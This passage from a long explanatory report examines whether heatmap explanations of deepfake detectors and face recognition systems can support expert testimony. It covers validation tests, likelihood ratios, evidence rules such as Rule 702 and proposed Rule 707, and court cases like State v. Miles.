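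A shortcut like this can pass every test described so far. Suppose a detector responds to JPEG compression, which tends to disturb detailed areas such as eyelashes more than a smooth cheek. Painting the eyes grey then lowers the score more than painting a matched patch on the cheek, and a good heatmap predicts both results. The expert would be right to say that the eyes affected the score, but a genuine photograph saved in the same way could give the same results. Kuturin and colleagues call this "a faithful map of the wrong cause". Biswas found that heatmaps are better where a detector is more accurate, but that does not rule out a shortcut, because this detector was extremely accurate on its own test set.

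An expert can check for some of this by re-saving the disputed photograph in several formats and qualities and recording the scores. The researchers did this with 1,500 real and 1,500 generated images, using eight encoding histories. Even with the repaired detector, 33.0% of the images crossed the threshold under at least one history. That included 59.1% of the generated images, which implies about 7% of the real ones. If the woman's photograph switches to "real" after one ordinary re-save, the court should hear about it. A stable verdict is less informative, because re-saving adds a step to a file's history but can't remove the earlier ones.

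### Edits that spill over their masks

Researchers often check heatmaps against a mask, a map of the area that an editing tool was supposed to change. Kuturin and colleagues compared 368 edited photographs with their originals, pixel by pixel, and found that how well the mask matches the actual changes depends heavily on the tool.

| Editing tool | Edited photographs | Median share of the changed area lying outside the mask |
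|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 183 | 34.5% |
| FLUX | 135 | 1.14% |
| Bria | 50 | 0.19% |

In 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside it. GPT Image 2 inserted objects into scenes, while the other two repainted a marked area, so the type of edit may explain part of the difference. The researchers also stored the pictures in a format that loses some detail, which limits how precisely anyone can identify what an edit changed.

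So a heatmap that highlights a wall beside an inserted vase may be correct even though the wall lies outside the mask, because the editing tool may have redrawn the wall and the detector may be responding to that. A lawyer who sees a neat outline around the vase can't conclude that the rest of the photograph is untouched. Where the original exists, subtracting it from the edited version gives a better reference than the mask.

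Labels can also be wrong. For one pair, the detector gave the photograph labelled real a probability of 0.9999 and the edited one 0.03. The researchers suspect that the first photograph was mislabelled.

### Partial forgeries

Researchers can locate the forged region more reliably if they assemble the forgery themselves. Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, started with pairs of videos, one real and one with a manipulated face. A program located the eyes, nose and mouth. For each part, they copied only its fake pixels into the real video, producing a forgery in which, for example, only the mouth was fake.

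They then measured what share of the heatmap's total value fell inside the fake part and counted how many of its 100 brightest pixels did. In their example of a heatmap concentrated around visible flaws, the share was 18.1%. Whether that is high depends on the size of the fake part, because a uniform heatmap's share would equal the fraction of the frame that the part covers. If the part covered 3% of the frame, 18.1% would be about six times the uniform heatmap's share.

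Even if the heatmap highlights the known location of the forgery in these videos, the forgery may not be the reason. Many heatmaps highlight mouths in genuine faces too, so the tester should run the same method on the untouched video and check whether the mouth is brighter in the heatmap of the forged version.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a person or a program may judge one part of a face by looking at another, for instance by noticing that a smiling mouth doesn't match frowning eyes. They still treat the fake part as the correct answer, because someone who asks why a video is fake expects to see the visible manipulation. That is reasonable for a display meant for users, but a heatmap that includes the genuine eyes may better explain what affected the score.

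Partial forgeries are more useful for measuring region effects, because the untouched video supplies the ideal replacement and no grey patch is needed. If a real frame scores −2.0 and the same frame with a fake mouth scores 1.0, the fake mouth has raised the score by 3.0. Some of that may come from the seam around the pasted mouth, so the tester also pastes in a genuine mouth from another recording of the same person. If that frame scores −1.4, the seam and the change of mouth account for roughly 0.6, leaving about 2.4 for whatever makes the mouth fake.

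A result like that shows that the detector responds to this kind of fake mouth. In casework, nobody has confirmed a manipulation, so the expert has to infer from the detector's response whether there was one. To do that, the expert also needs to know how often genuine mouths produce the same response.

### Correct verdicts with unsupported evidence

Some newer detectors give a written explanation, such as "jawline blending artifact", with their verdict. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Cue Is Evidence*, studied how often the verdict is right but the explanation is not, a problem Kuckreja and colleagues had described earlier the same year. Zhou, Luo and colleagues counted a statement as unsupported if the flaw it mentions is absent from the image, can't be verified at the image's resolution, or is too vague to locate. A correct verdict counts as a failure if any statement in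 its explanation is unsupported.

These are some of the results on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos:

| Detector | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with unsupported evidence | Same, judging one random statement per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFAA | 94.80% | 62.8% | 49.8% |
| FakeShield | 98.35% | 41.2% | 30.9% |
| EDD | 99.05% | 38.5% | 29.4% |
| PATE-Forensics | 98.90% | 36.4% | 26.9% |
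| Zhou and colleagues' own | 99.12% | 21.6% | 11.5% |

The last column matters because a detector that produces more statements has more chances to fail. By the stricter count, the rates across four collections were about 36% to 72% for earlier detectors and 22% to 27% for the new one. EDD was right 99% of the time on FaceForensics++, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee sound evidence.

Zhou and colleagues blame the training data. Developers often write the example explanations from records of how each forgery was made. If the records show that a program swapped the lower face, the explanation mentions the jawline, whether or not anything is visible there. When people inspected samples from nine collections, they found visible evidence for only 21% to 52% of such statements. A detector trained on these examples learns to describe flaws that nobody can find in the picture.

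A second AI model made most of the judgements about support and agreed with the majority of three human judges 87.4% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also chose the final version of their own detector for its low rate of unsupported evidence on held-out data, which may favour it in the comparison. The gap is too large for either problem to change the overall conclusion.

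A supported statement shows that a flaw is visible in the image, but the flaw may have had no effect on the verdict. If a detector's explanation mentions an uneven jawline, the expert should check that the jawline is uneven, then repair it in a copy to see whether the score falls. A genuine photograph can also have an uneven jawline because of a shadow or a beard.

### How CorrRISE explains a face match

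In face recognition, the claim about the world is that two photographs show the same person. CorrRISE, a widely used way to explain a match, builds its heatmap from correlations. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, describe the procedure:

1. Place ten black squares, each 30 pixels wide, at random on the first photograph. On their pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, this hides roughly half of the image.
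2. Compute the similarity between the masked photograph and the unmasked second one.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random squares.
4. For each pixel, correlate two lists of 1,000 numbers: whether the pixel was visible, and the similarity score. A positive correlation marks the pixel as similar to the other face, and a negative one marks it as dissimilar.
5. Do the same for the second photograph.

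They mask one photograph at a time because two masked faces may match on account of the masks.

This correlation is different from the faithfulness correlation, which compares predicted with measured changes. Since a pixel is either visible or hidden, it is really a rescaled average effect:

r = (average score when visible − average score when hidden) × √[q(1 − q)] / s

Here q is the share of masks that leave the pixel visible, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. If q is 0.5, s is 0.10, and hiding an area around the nose lowers similarity by 0.10 on average, then r is 0.5. If hiding it lowers similarity by 0.01 and s is 0.01, r is again 0.5. The experiments are interventions, but r, like the faithfulness correlation, doesn't measure the size of the effect, so hiding two noses that are equally bright on the map can change similarity by amounts that differ tenfold.

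The masks can also produce misleading negative values. Because the number of squares is fixed, each square that lands on the background leaves one fewer to cover the face. Hiding the background therefore tends to go with a higher score, even if the model ignores the background. This may partly explain why, as *FAME* reports, CorrRISE's dissimilarity maps often highlight the background.

Lu and colleagues tested the similarity maps by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how fast recognition accuracy fell. On a standard collection, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 23.4% for CorrRISE, 25.5% for the next best of eight other methods and 50.0% for Grad-CAM. The maps also became meaningless when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as they should.

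The most instructive examples for a court are two mistakes in which the network matched photographs of different people who look alike. In both, CorrRISE highlighted the nose and mouth, somewhat less brightly than for the true matches. Those maps may describe the network's behaviour quite accurately and so explain why it made the mistakes, but a reader could not tell from them that the matches were wrong.

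### Changing identity in a known region

Nobody can mark which pixels make a face belong to a particular person, so researchers have no mask to compare with a face recognition heatmap. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, addressed this with a test called the inpainting game. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and used an inpainting program to make eight altered versions of each photograph, each with a different facial region redrawn, such as the nose or the eyebrows. Each altered face is meant to pass for another person while differing from the original only in the redrawn region.

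Each round of the game uses a triplet: a photograph of a person, another photograph of the same person, and a redrawn version of that second photograph. The researchers made 3,648 triplets. The heatmap has to show which part of the first photograph makes it match the second photograph better than the redrawn version.

To score the heatmap, the researchers also redraw the same region in the first photograph, but they don't give this version to the heatmap method. They copy its pixels into the first photograph, starting where the heatmap is brightest, and check whether the network switches to the redrawn identity. With a good heatmap, the switch happens while few pixels outside the redrawn region are highlighted. For one network, the best method produced the switch in 43.8% of triplets when at most 1% of the unchanged pixels could be highlighted by mistake, and in 81.6% when the limit was 5%.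 The rates for an older method were 14.3% and 62.6%.

This is a better replacement than a black square, because the altered face still looks like a face and the location of the change is certain. But the people in the redrawn photographs don't exist, so only the network's scores determine whether a redrawn face counts as a different person. Most of the redrawn faces were too similar to the originals for a given network to tell apart, and the researchers used only those it could. For one network, this left 543 of the 3,648 triplets.

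The game can therefore show that a heatmap highlights the features a network uses to distinguish two similar faces, but not that those features distinguish real people, such as two brothers with the same nose.

### One pair or one person

An expert may also want to say that a system recognises a man by his nose, which is a claim about all photographs of him. In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps support such claims, using seven networks and 1,680 people with at least two photographs each. For each person, they averaged the heatmaps from different pairs of photographs, made a mask from the brightest 1% of pixels in the average, and applied it to every photograph of that person.

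The average accuracy of the seven networks without a mask was about 0.967. With 1% of the pixels masked, the averages were:

| Heatmap method | Black | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.966 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.966 |
| S-RISE | 0.923 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| CorrRISE | 0.957 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| LayerCAM | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.966 |

(Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM, and S-RISE adapts RISE to faces.)

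CorrRISE, which did best on individual pairs in Lu and colleagues' tests, had almost no effect here. The comparison is slightly unfair, because CorrRISE is meant to explain a single pair and Borsukiewicz and colleagues had to rewrite the program from its published description. Still, the result is a good reason not to generalise from one pair. Two photographs may be similar because both show an open mouth or have the same lighting, and a third photograph of the man may have neither.

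The largest drop in this comparison was for a version of the FaceNet network trained on the VGGFace2 dataset. Blacking out 1% of the pixels, chosen with Grad-CAM++, cut its accuracy from 0.965 to 0.549. Yet blurring had almost no effect on average across the seven networks.

Some details suggest caution about the size of the drop. With Grad-CAM masks on the same network, hiding 0.5% of the pixels cut accuracy to 0.747, and hiding 5% cut it only to 0.740. In a later experiment on photographs with varied poses, Grad-CAM++ masks made with this network cut the accuracy of all seven networks to between 0.04 and 0.15. One possible explanation is that some masks covered much more than 1% of the picture. If a heatmap is zero everywhere, all its pixels tie for the highest value, and software that masks every pixel at or above a cut-off will mask the whole face. Black or grey masks would then hide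 the face completely, while a blurred face might stay recognisable. This is a guess, and the pixels may instead matter a great deal to these networks. Counting the masked pixels in each photograph would show whether this happened, and the same check is worth making in casework.

### What would support a claim about the world

To connect a score with a photograph's origin, the expert needs test images of known origin that resemble the disputed one in subject, resolution, camera and file history. Suppose the expert collects 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 generated ones like the woman's, and the detector gives a score of 4.0 or more to 10 of the genuine ones and 600 of the generated ones. A score that high is then 60 times as common among generated photographs as among genuine ones, which makes it evidence about the disputed photograph's origin. The expert doesn't need a heatmap to obtain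 this evidence. The probability of the claim also depends on the other evidence in the case.

Error rates from small tests are uncertain. Even if none of 300 genuine photographs scored 4.0 or more, the true rate of such scores could still be about 1%. Results also depend on which generators made the test images. Kuturin and colleagues' final detector had an overall PR-AUC of 0.892, but only 0.366 on images from one of the ten generators. That drop may partly reflect the fact that images from a single generator are rarer in the test set. In three trials that left a whole family of generators out of training, PR-AUC on the omitted family ranged from 0.919 to 0.979. An error rate measured on one set of generators may therefore be badly wrong for an untested generator.

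A claim about a particular region needs its own error rates. Suppose the expert tests 200 photographs in which only the mouth is fake, and the mouth has the largest region effect in 160 of them. Suppose the mouth also has the largest effect in 120 of 200 genuine photographs that the detector wrongly classified as generated. This result is then only about 1.3 times as common when the mouth is fake, so it is very weak evidence of a fake mouth.

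Independent evidence can come from the earlier stages in the table. The camera's original file, an earlier upload or a generator's own records could answer the question without a detector. Physical evidence in the picture, such as shadows that fit no single light source, may also help if an examiner can rule out ordinary explanations. A heatmap from the same detector isn't independent, because it reflects any shortcuts the detector uses. A second detector may share those shortcuts if its developers trained it on the same collection.

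For face recognition, the expert needs scores for pairs of different people who look as alike as the two faces in the case, in photographs of similar quality. It also matters how the pair was found. Williford and colleagues set their threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between different people would give a false match. If the police search a database of a million people with such a system, they should expect around 100 false matches, and the highest-scoring one will look convincing. The heatmap for that false match may well highlight the eyes and nose, as it would for a true match.

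A trained examiner can add a different kind of evidence by comparing scars, moles and the shape of facial features. Williford and colleagues found no sign in their heatmaps that the networks they tested used local marks such as scars and moles. The comparison is most useful if the examiner makes it before learning the score.

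## Writing the forensic statement

The expert must now describe the results for the man's photograph in a report for a judge, a jury and an opposing expert. The detector gave the photograph a log-odds of 4.0, against a threshold of 0, and replacing the mouth lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.1 without changing the detector's verdict. The law of evidence and forensic scientists' own reporting standards govern what the expert may say about these results.

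### The rules for expert testimony

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies to anyone who testifies as an expert. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
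- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The mouth experiment easily meets the requirement for data, since anyone with the same software can repeat it and get the same numbers. Its helpfulness is harder to show, because a list of the pixels that moved a score may not help anyone decide whether a disputed photograph is genuine. The requirement about application also bars the expert from concluding that the mouth is fake just because it affected the score.

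Courts can reconsider a method they have accepted. Pease, Strauss and Goff report in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static* that New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a hearing in June 2026 on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, which courts had accepted for more than a century. Developers can replace a detector within months, so an old ruling or validation study may count for even less.

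Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover a witness who ran a program without understanding it. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

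The proposal has stalled. The committee revised its draft in May 2026 but decided against a new round of public comment for now, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). At panels in October, speakers struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 702 applies to an expert who testifies about a detector whether or not the proposal is adopted.

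The draft note to Rule 707 is still a useful guide to what a judge may ask. It covers whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually treat its reliability as unproven. The party offering the result could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and present validation studies that show a low error rate.

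A judge can't learn how often the detector is wrong from a heatmap, which shows only which regions moved a score. A lawyer may still want to offer one as the missing explanation.

The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, in reserve. Under it, anyone who calls a photograph an AI fabrication must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the photograph must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. A detector's score, together with error rates on similar photographs, might be enough for the first step. The mouth result shouldn't be enough, because a genuine photograph could produce it too. Deepfake challenges seem to have been rare so far, since only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported one.

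### Standards from forensic science

ISO 21043 is the international standard for forensic science, and its parts on interpretation and reporting date from 2025. It distinguishes investigative opinions, which suggest explanations worth pursuing, from evaluative opinions, which weigh a finding under competing explanations. The mouth result can be an investigative lead, prompting an examiner to check the mouth for traces of editing. For an evaluative opinion, the expert would need to know how often such a result occurs with edited mouths and with unedited ones.

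The 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) requires balance, logic, robustness and transparency. Balance means considering the finding under at least two competing propositions, usually one from each side. Logic means giving the probability of the finding if a proposition is true, and leaving the probability of the proposition itself to the court. A robust opinion can withstand cross-examination about its data, and a transparent one lets the reader follow each step from the finding to the opinion.

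The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) recommends that trained examiners compare faces feature by feature, which it treats as distinct from an automated search. A heatmap that is bright over two noses therefore can't replace an examiner's comparison of the noses. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) has guidance on authenticating images that covers the file's structure and metadata as well as the visible content, so running a detector is only a small part of the examiner's job.

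### What courts have done with face recognition results

In *State v. Miles*, the police were investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded about two blocks away and identified one man as "Fat Daddy". Officers ran that man's Instagram photograph through a face recognition system, which returned Tybear Miles among its possible matches. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend later recognised him in other footage, but no witness identified him as the shooter.

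Prosecutors gave the defence the results of two searches, each with ten possible matches. Miles was eighth on one list, and five different images of him took the top five places on the other. Fasciale (2026) recounts in *State v. Tybear Miles* that the State Police had no record of any request related to the case, and that the public defender's office found it "very unclear" where the results had come from.

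The prosecution argued that the search was only an investigative tool whose results it would not use at trial. In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously ordered the prosecution to disclose which tools the police had used and how. The court reasoned that this information was relevant to the search's reliability and could help the defence challenge the identifications or point to another suspect. According to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026), the order covers the software's name and maker, public information about its error rates, and the original photograph. The court did not require the source code at this stage because the defence did not yet know whether it needed it.

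The two lists might have differed because the searches used different photographs, databases or settings. A report can state these, but a heatmap of the match would not have explained the difference.

Late disclosure can lead a court to reverse a conviction. In a Maryland case described by the Public Justice Center, prosecutors revealed only days before Craig Johnson's trial that they had used face recognition. They didn't identify the software or say whether it had produced other leads, and an appellate court reversed his conviction.

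Courts and experts disagree about whether facial recognition results themselves belong in evidence. Lesley (2026) reports in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* that a Minnesota judge excluded them because the algorithm did not "consistently produce accurate results". In *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, Rege draws on experience as an expert witness at a Minnesota hearing and considers the technology well established, though as an investigative tool and not a "smoking gun".

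Police forces already print that limit on their results. The Michigan State Police form quoted by Garvie (2023) is marked in capital letters as "an investigative lead only". Such warnings don't always work. A Kentucky detective's department had a similar policy, but Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that the detective arrested him based on a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank in question. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, holding that the police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). An expert should therefore put the limits of a finding next to the finding, because readers can easily skip a general warning at the top of the page.

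Courts can also settle disputes about fake images without a detector. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a California judge who noticed that a speaker's mouth movements didn't match the words, found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-altered evidence and dismissed their case. In a Canadian case, the accused said videos of them with a handgun might be deepfakes. The court rejected this as raising the "spectre of AI", partly because the people in the videos looked like the accused did when arrested.

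### A validated method and an untested photograph

Rule 702 separates the reliability of a method from its application to the case. General validation covers the method, and in this case could include the detector's error rates, the laboratory's record of finding planted causes with its replacement test, and the heatmap method's average faithfulness correlation. Evidence about the man's photograph comes only from running the detector on it and on altered copies of it.

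Suppose a published study reports an average correlation of 0.80 over 1,000 photographs. That average could come from 900 photographs with a correlation of 0.90 and 100 with a correlation of −0.10. If the man's photograph resembles the 100, its heatmap is misleading, and the expert could not tell that from the average. The study may also have used a different version of the detector or a different replacement.

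Even the photograph's own correlation of 0.93 can't replace a test of the region, as the hairline showed.

The test takes 41 seconds at half a second per run. It requires 82 runs: one for the original image, 24 for eight regions with three replacements each, and 57 for 19 control positions for the mouth with the same three replacements. An expert who has access to the detector but cites a published average instead of running the test should have to explain why.

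General validation is still essential because tests on one photograph can't show how often the detector is wrong. The expert needs both kinds of evidence and should report them separately.

### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if proposition A is true / probability of the finding if proposition B is true

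Let A be "an image generator produced this photograph" and B be "a camera produced it". Suppose the expert has collected 1,000 photographs of each kind that resemble the man's, and that scores of 4.0 or more are 60 times as common among the generated ones, as in the woman's case. The likelihood ratio might then seem to be 60.

But that isn't quite the right ratio, because the expert knows the score was 4.0, not 7 or 8. Very high scores are especially common among generated photographs, so including them exaggerates the evidence. Suppose 120 of the generated photographs and 8 of the genuine ones scored between 3.75 and 4.25. The likelihood ratio is then 0.120 / 0.008, or 15. With only eight genuine photographs in that range, its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 31. On the ENFSI guideline's verbal scale, a ratio of 2 to 10 is weak support and one of 10 to 100 is moderate support, so the interval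 falls partly in each category.

The expert supplies the ratio of 15. To judge how likely it is that the photograph was generated, the court has to weigh the other evidence and multiply the odds based on it by 15. If those odds are 1 to 100, the result is 15 to 100, a probability of about 13%. The photograph is 15 times as likely to be generated as genuine only if those odds are even, which gives a probability of about 94%.

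A log-odds of 4.0 from the detector corresponds to odds of 55 to 1, but those odds aren't a likelihood ratio either, because they partly reflect the mix of genuine and generated photographs in the training set. If a detector was trained on ten genuine photographs for every generated one and its probabilities were accurate for that mix, odds of 55 to 1 would imply a likelihood ratio of about 550. The expert therefore has to measure the likelihood ratio, which was 15 on the expert's test photographs.

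A region effect compares the detector's odds for two pictures, the original photograph and a copy the expert has altered. If painting the mouth grey lowers the log-odds by 1.1, the detector's odds that the photograph is fake fall to a third. That factor of three is easy to mistake for a likelihood ratio, which would compare how often a finding occurs with fake mouths and with genuine ones. The expert therefore can't use it to say that the mouth makes the photograph three times as likely to be fake.

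An expert could obtain a likelihood ratio for the region effect by measuring the effect in many photographs of both kinds. In the earlier example of 200 fake mouths and 200 genuine ones, that ratio was only about 1.3. Multiplying it by the 15 would also be wrong, because the 1.3 is about a manipulated mouth, the 15 is about a wholly generated photograph, and both come from the same detector's response to the same pixels.

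The correlation of 0.93 is even further from a likelihood ratio, since it summarizes how well eight predictions matched eight measurements. An expert who mentions it in court should explain this immediately, because a juror could easily mistake it for 93% certainty.

### What the evidence allows the expert to write

| Evidence held | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
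|---|---|---|
| A heatmap that is brightest at the mouth, untested | "This explanation method gave the mouth its highest value." | "The detector relied on the mouth." |
| A published average correlation of 0.80 | "The method predicted score changes fairly well, on average, in that study." | "The heatmap of this photograph is accurate." |
| A correlation of 0.93 over eight grey regions | "The heatmap's values broadly tracked the score changes we measured in this photograph." | "The highlighted regions caused the result." |
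| A drop of 1.1 with grey paint, and no other test | "Painting the mouth grey lowered the log-odds from 4.0 to 2.9." | "The detector found something suspicious about the mouth." |
| Drops of 0.5 to 1.1 with three replacements, and 0.1 or less on average for matched patches | "Replacing the mouth lowered the score by more than replacing the average matched patch." | "Somebody manipulated the mouth." |
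| A score of at least 2.9 after every single replacement | "No single replacement we tried changed the verdict." | "The verdict rested on the mouth." |
| No change when the hairline was grey | "Painting the hairline grey did not change the score." | "The hairline is irrelevant to the detector." |
| 120 of 1,000 generated and 8 of 1,000 genuine photographs with similar scores | "A score like this is about 15 times as probable for photographs from the generators we tested as for genuine ones." | "This photograph is 15 times as likely to be generated as genuine." |

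A statement about the mouth could then read as follows:

> I ran version 2.3 of the detector on the file I was given. It returned a log-odds of 4.0, which is above the threshold of 0, so the verdict was "generated". Replacing the mouth lowered the log-odds by 0.5 to 1.1, depending on what I put in its place. Patches of the same shape at 19 other positions lowered it by at most 0.1 on average. With grey patches, the individual results ranged from a rise of 0.2 to a drop of 0.4. I also painted seven other regions grey, one at a time. No single replacement changed the verdict, and the lowest log-odds was 2.9. I did not test regions in combination. The mouth region affected this detector's score for this photograph. These results do not show that anyone manipulated the mouth or that the verdict depended on it.

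The statement refers to "the mouth region" because the tests can't fully separate the effect of removing the mouth from the effect of whatever replaced it. It gives the range for the control patches as well as their average because the average could be 0.1 even if one patch mattered as much as the mouth.

The admission about combinations also matters because the effects may not be additive, as the example of the woman's eyes and mouth showed. The eight drops under grey paint add up to 2.3, which would leave a score of 1.7 if the effects were additive. Testing the combinations would be better and would take only a few minutes.

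When testifying, the expert might shorten this to "Covering the mouth made the program less confident, but it still classified the picture as generated." An opinion about the photograph's origin belongs in a separate paragraph with the likelihood ratio, so that nobody takes the mouth result as support for it.

### What the report must disclose

| Item | What to give for the man's photograph |
|---|---|
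| Software | Name, maker, version, threshold and who set it |
| File | Where it came from, how the software cropped and resized it, and its scores after ordinary re-saving |
| Regions | The outline of each region, who chose it, when, and whether a heatmap suggested it |
| Replacements | The exact grey value, the strength of the blur, and the inpainting program with its settings |
| Controls | All 19 positions, the rule for choosing them, and every result |
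| Uncertainty | The range across replacements and outlines, and intervals for anything estimated from a sample |
| Failed tests | The heatmap's wrong prediction for the hairline, and any heatmaps, metrics or regions that the expert tried and dropped |
| Error rates | Rates on photographs like this one, separately for each generator, with a list of what nobody has tested |

If the report relies on a heatmap, it also needs to state the method's settings and assumptions. Sarpong and Commey want every study that uses heatmaps to do this.

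In *State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey case, the defence asked for a list of the facial measurements or marks that the system used, and asked whether it weighted them differently (LexBlog, *eDiscovery Implications of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2024). A modern neural network has millions of learned weights but usually no list of facial marks with a weight for each, so such a request has no simple answer. An expert shouldn't present a heatmap as that list, because a heatmap describes one comparison under one method's assumptions.

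If a vendor objects that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, courts can seal records and issue protective orders (Alexander, 2026). The table doesn't require source code, but the other side needs access to the same version of the software to repeat the tests. If the vendor has since replaced that version, the report should say so.

### Questions for cross-examination

1. **Which version of the software produced this score, and which version did your error rates come from?** If they differ, the error rates may not apply.
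2. **Had you seen any scores when you chose the mouth?** A region chosen because it had the largest drop needs a stricter comparison than one chosen beforehand.
3. **How many heatmaps, regions and replacements did you try?** The answer should match the report, including the tests that failed.
4. **What was the largest drop when you covered something other than the mouth?** For control patches in this case it was 0.4. The left eye, which was one of the eight regions, gave 0.8.
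5. **What was the verdict after you covered the mouth?** It was still "generated", and a jury might not realise this from a discussion of drops in log-odds.
6. **How often does the mouth have an effect this large in genuine photographs that the detector gets wrong?** An expert who doesn't know can't treat the effect as evidence of manipulation.
7. **Does the verdict change if you re-save the file?** If it does, the detector may be responding to compression.
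8. **If the mouth were genuine, which of your results would have been different?** For the replacement tests alone, the honest answer is that the expert doesn't know.

For a face recognition match, the lawyer should also ask where the person ranked on the list and who else was on it. Training material from Courthouse Libraries BC suggests asking whether a professional reviewer examined the match and whether a second person verified it without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

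### Whether a court should see the heatmap

None of the court decisions described here depended on a heatmap, but the objections to AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka* (2024) apply to heatmaps fairly well. The Washington court excluded the video because the enhancement used opaque methods to represent what the model "thought should be shown", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The court also expected a time-consuming trial within a trial about the process. A red patch over a man's mouth could mislead in a similar way, because it seems to mark where somebody tampered with the picture. Correcting that impression could take an hour of testimony about replacements and controls.

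An expert for either side can also choose from seventeen heatmap methods and show the jury whichever picture suits the client. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work on how this ambiguity lets companies select explanations that are hard to contest.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more broadly that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be as complicated as the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. People can follow the actual calculation of an interpretable model, for instance because it adds up a few scores for named features.

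That is a good reason to build such models for forensic work, but if a black-box detector produced the disputed verdict, a second model can explain only its own score. Interpretable models also need testing, as the bird classifiers with named features showed. Even a model that visibly adds up its features can still misclassify photographs as real or fake.

*86% fake*, by the law firm Kennedys, goes further and suggests that a tool probably doesn't belong in court if the expert can't explain its conclusion in plain language. The draft note to Rule 707 would sometimes accept validation studies instead, which seems better. Even without a heatmap, a detector with well-measured error rates on similar photographs provides stronger evidence of a photograph's origin than one with a detailed heatmap but no error rates.

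Excluding region tests would mainly hurt the side that wants to challenge a detector. Suppose the man's photograph had a date stamp in the corner, and painting over the stamp lowered the log-odds from 4.0 to −1.0, while painting over matched patches had no effect. The court would then have a strong reason to distrust the detector's verdict, though not proof that the photograph is genuine, and the opposing expert should be free to explain this. The expert could do so with a table of scores and a copy of the photograph with the stamp painted over, without showing a heatmap.

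The same approach works for the mouth. The heatmap should be disclosed to the other side because it may have influenced which regions the expert tested. The jury doesn't need to see it unless a witness relies on it. If nobody claims that the mouth matters, the judge could reasonably leave out the mouth result too, since it is almost no help in deciding whether the photograph is genuine. If a witness has already told the jury that the detector "caught" a fake mouth, the qualified statement is useful because the jury learns from it that the detector returned the same verdict with the mouth painted over.
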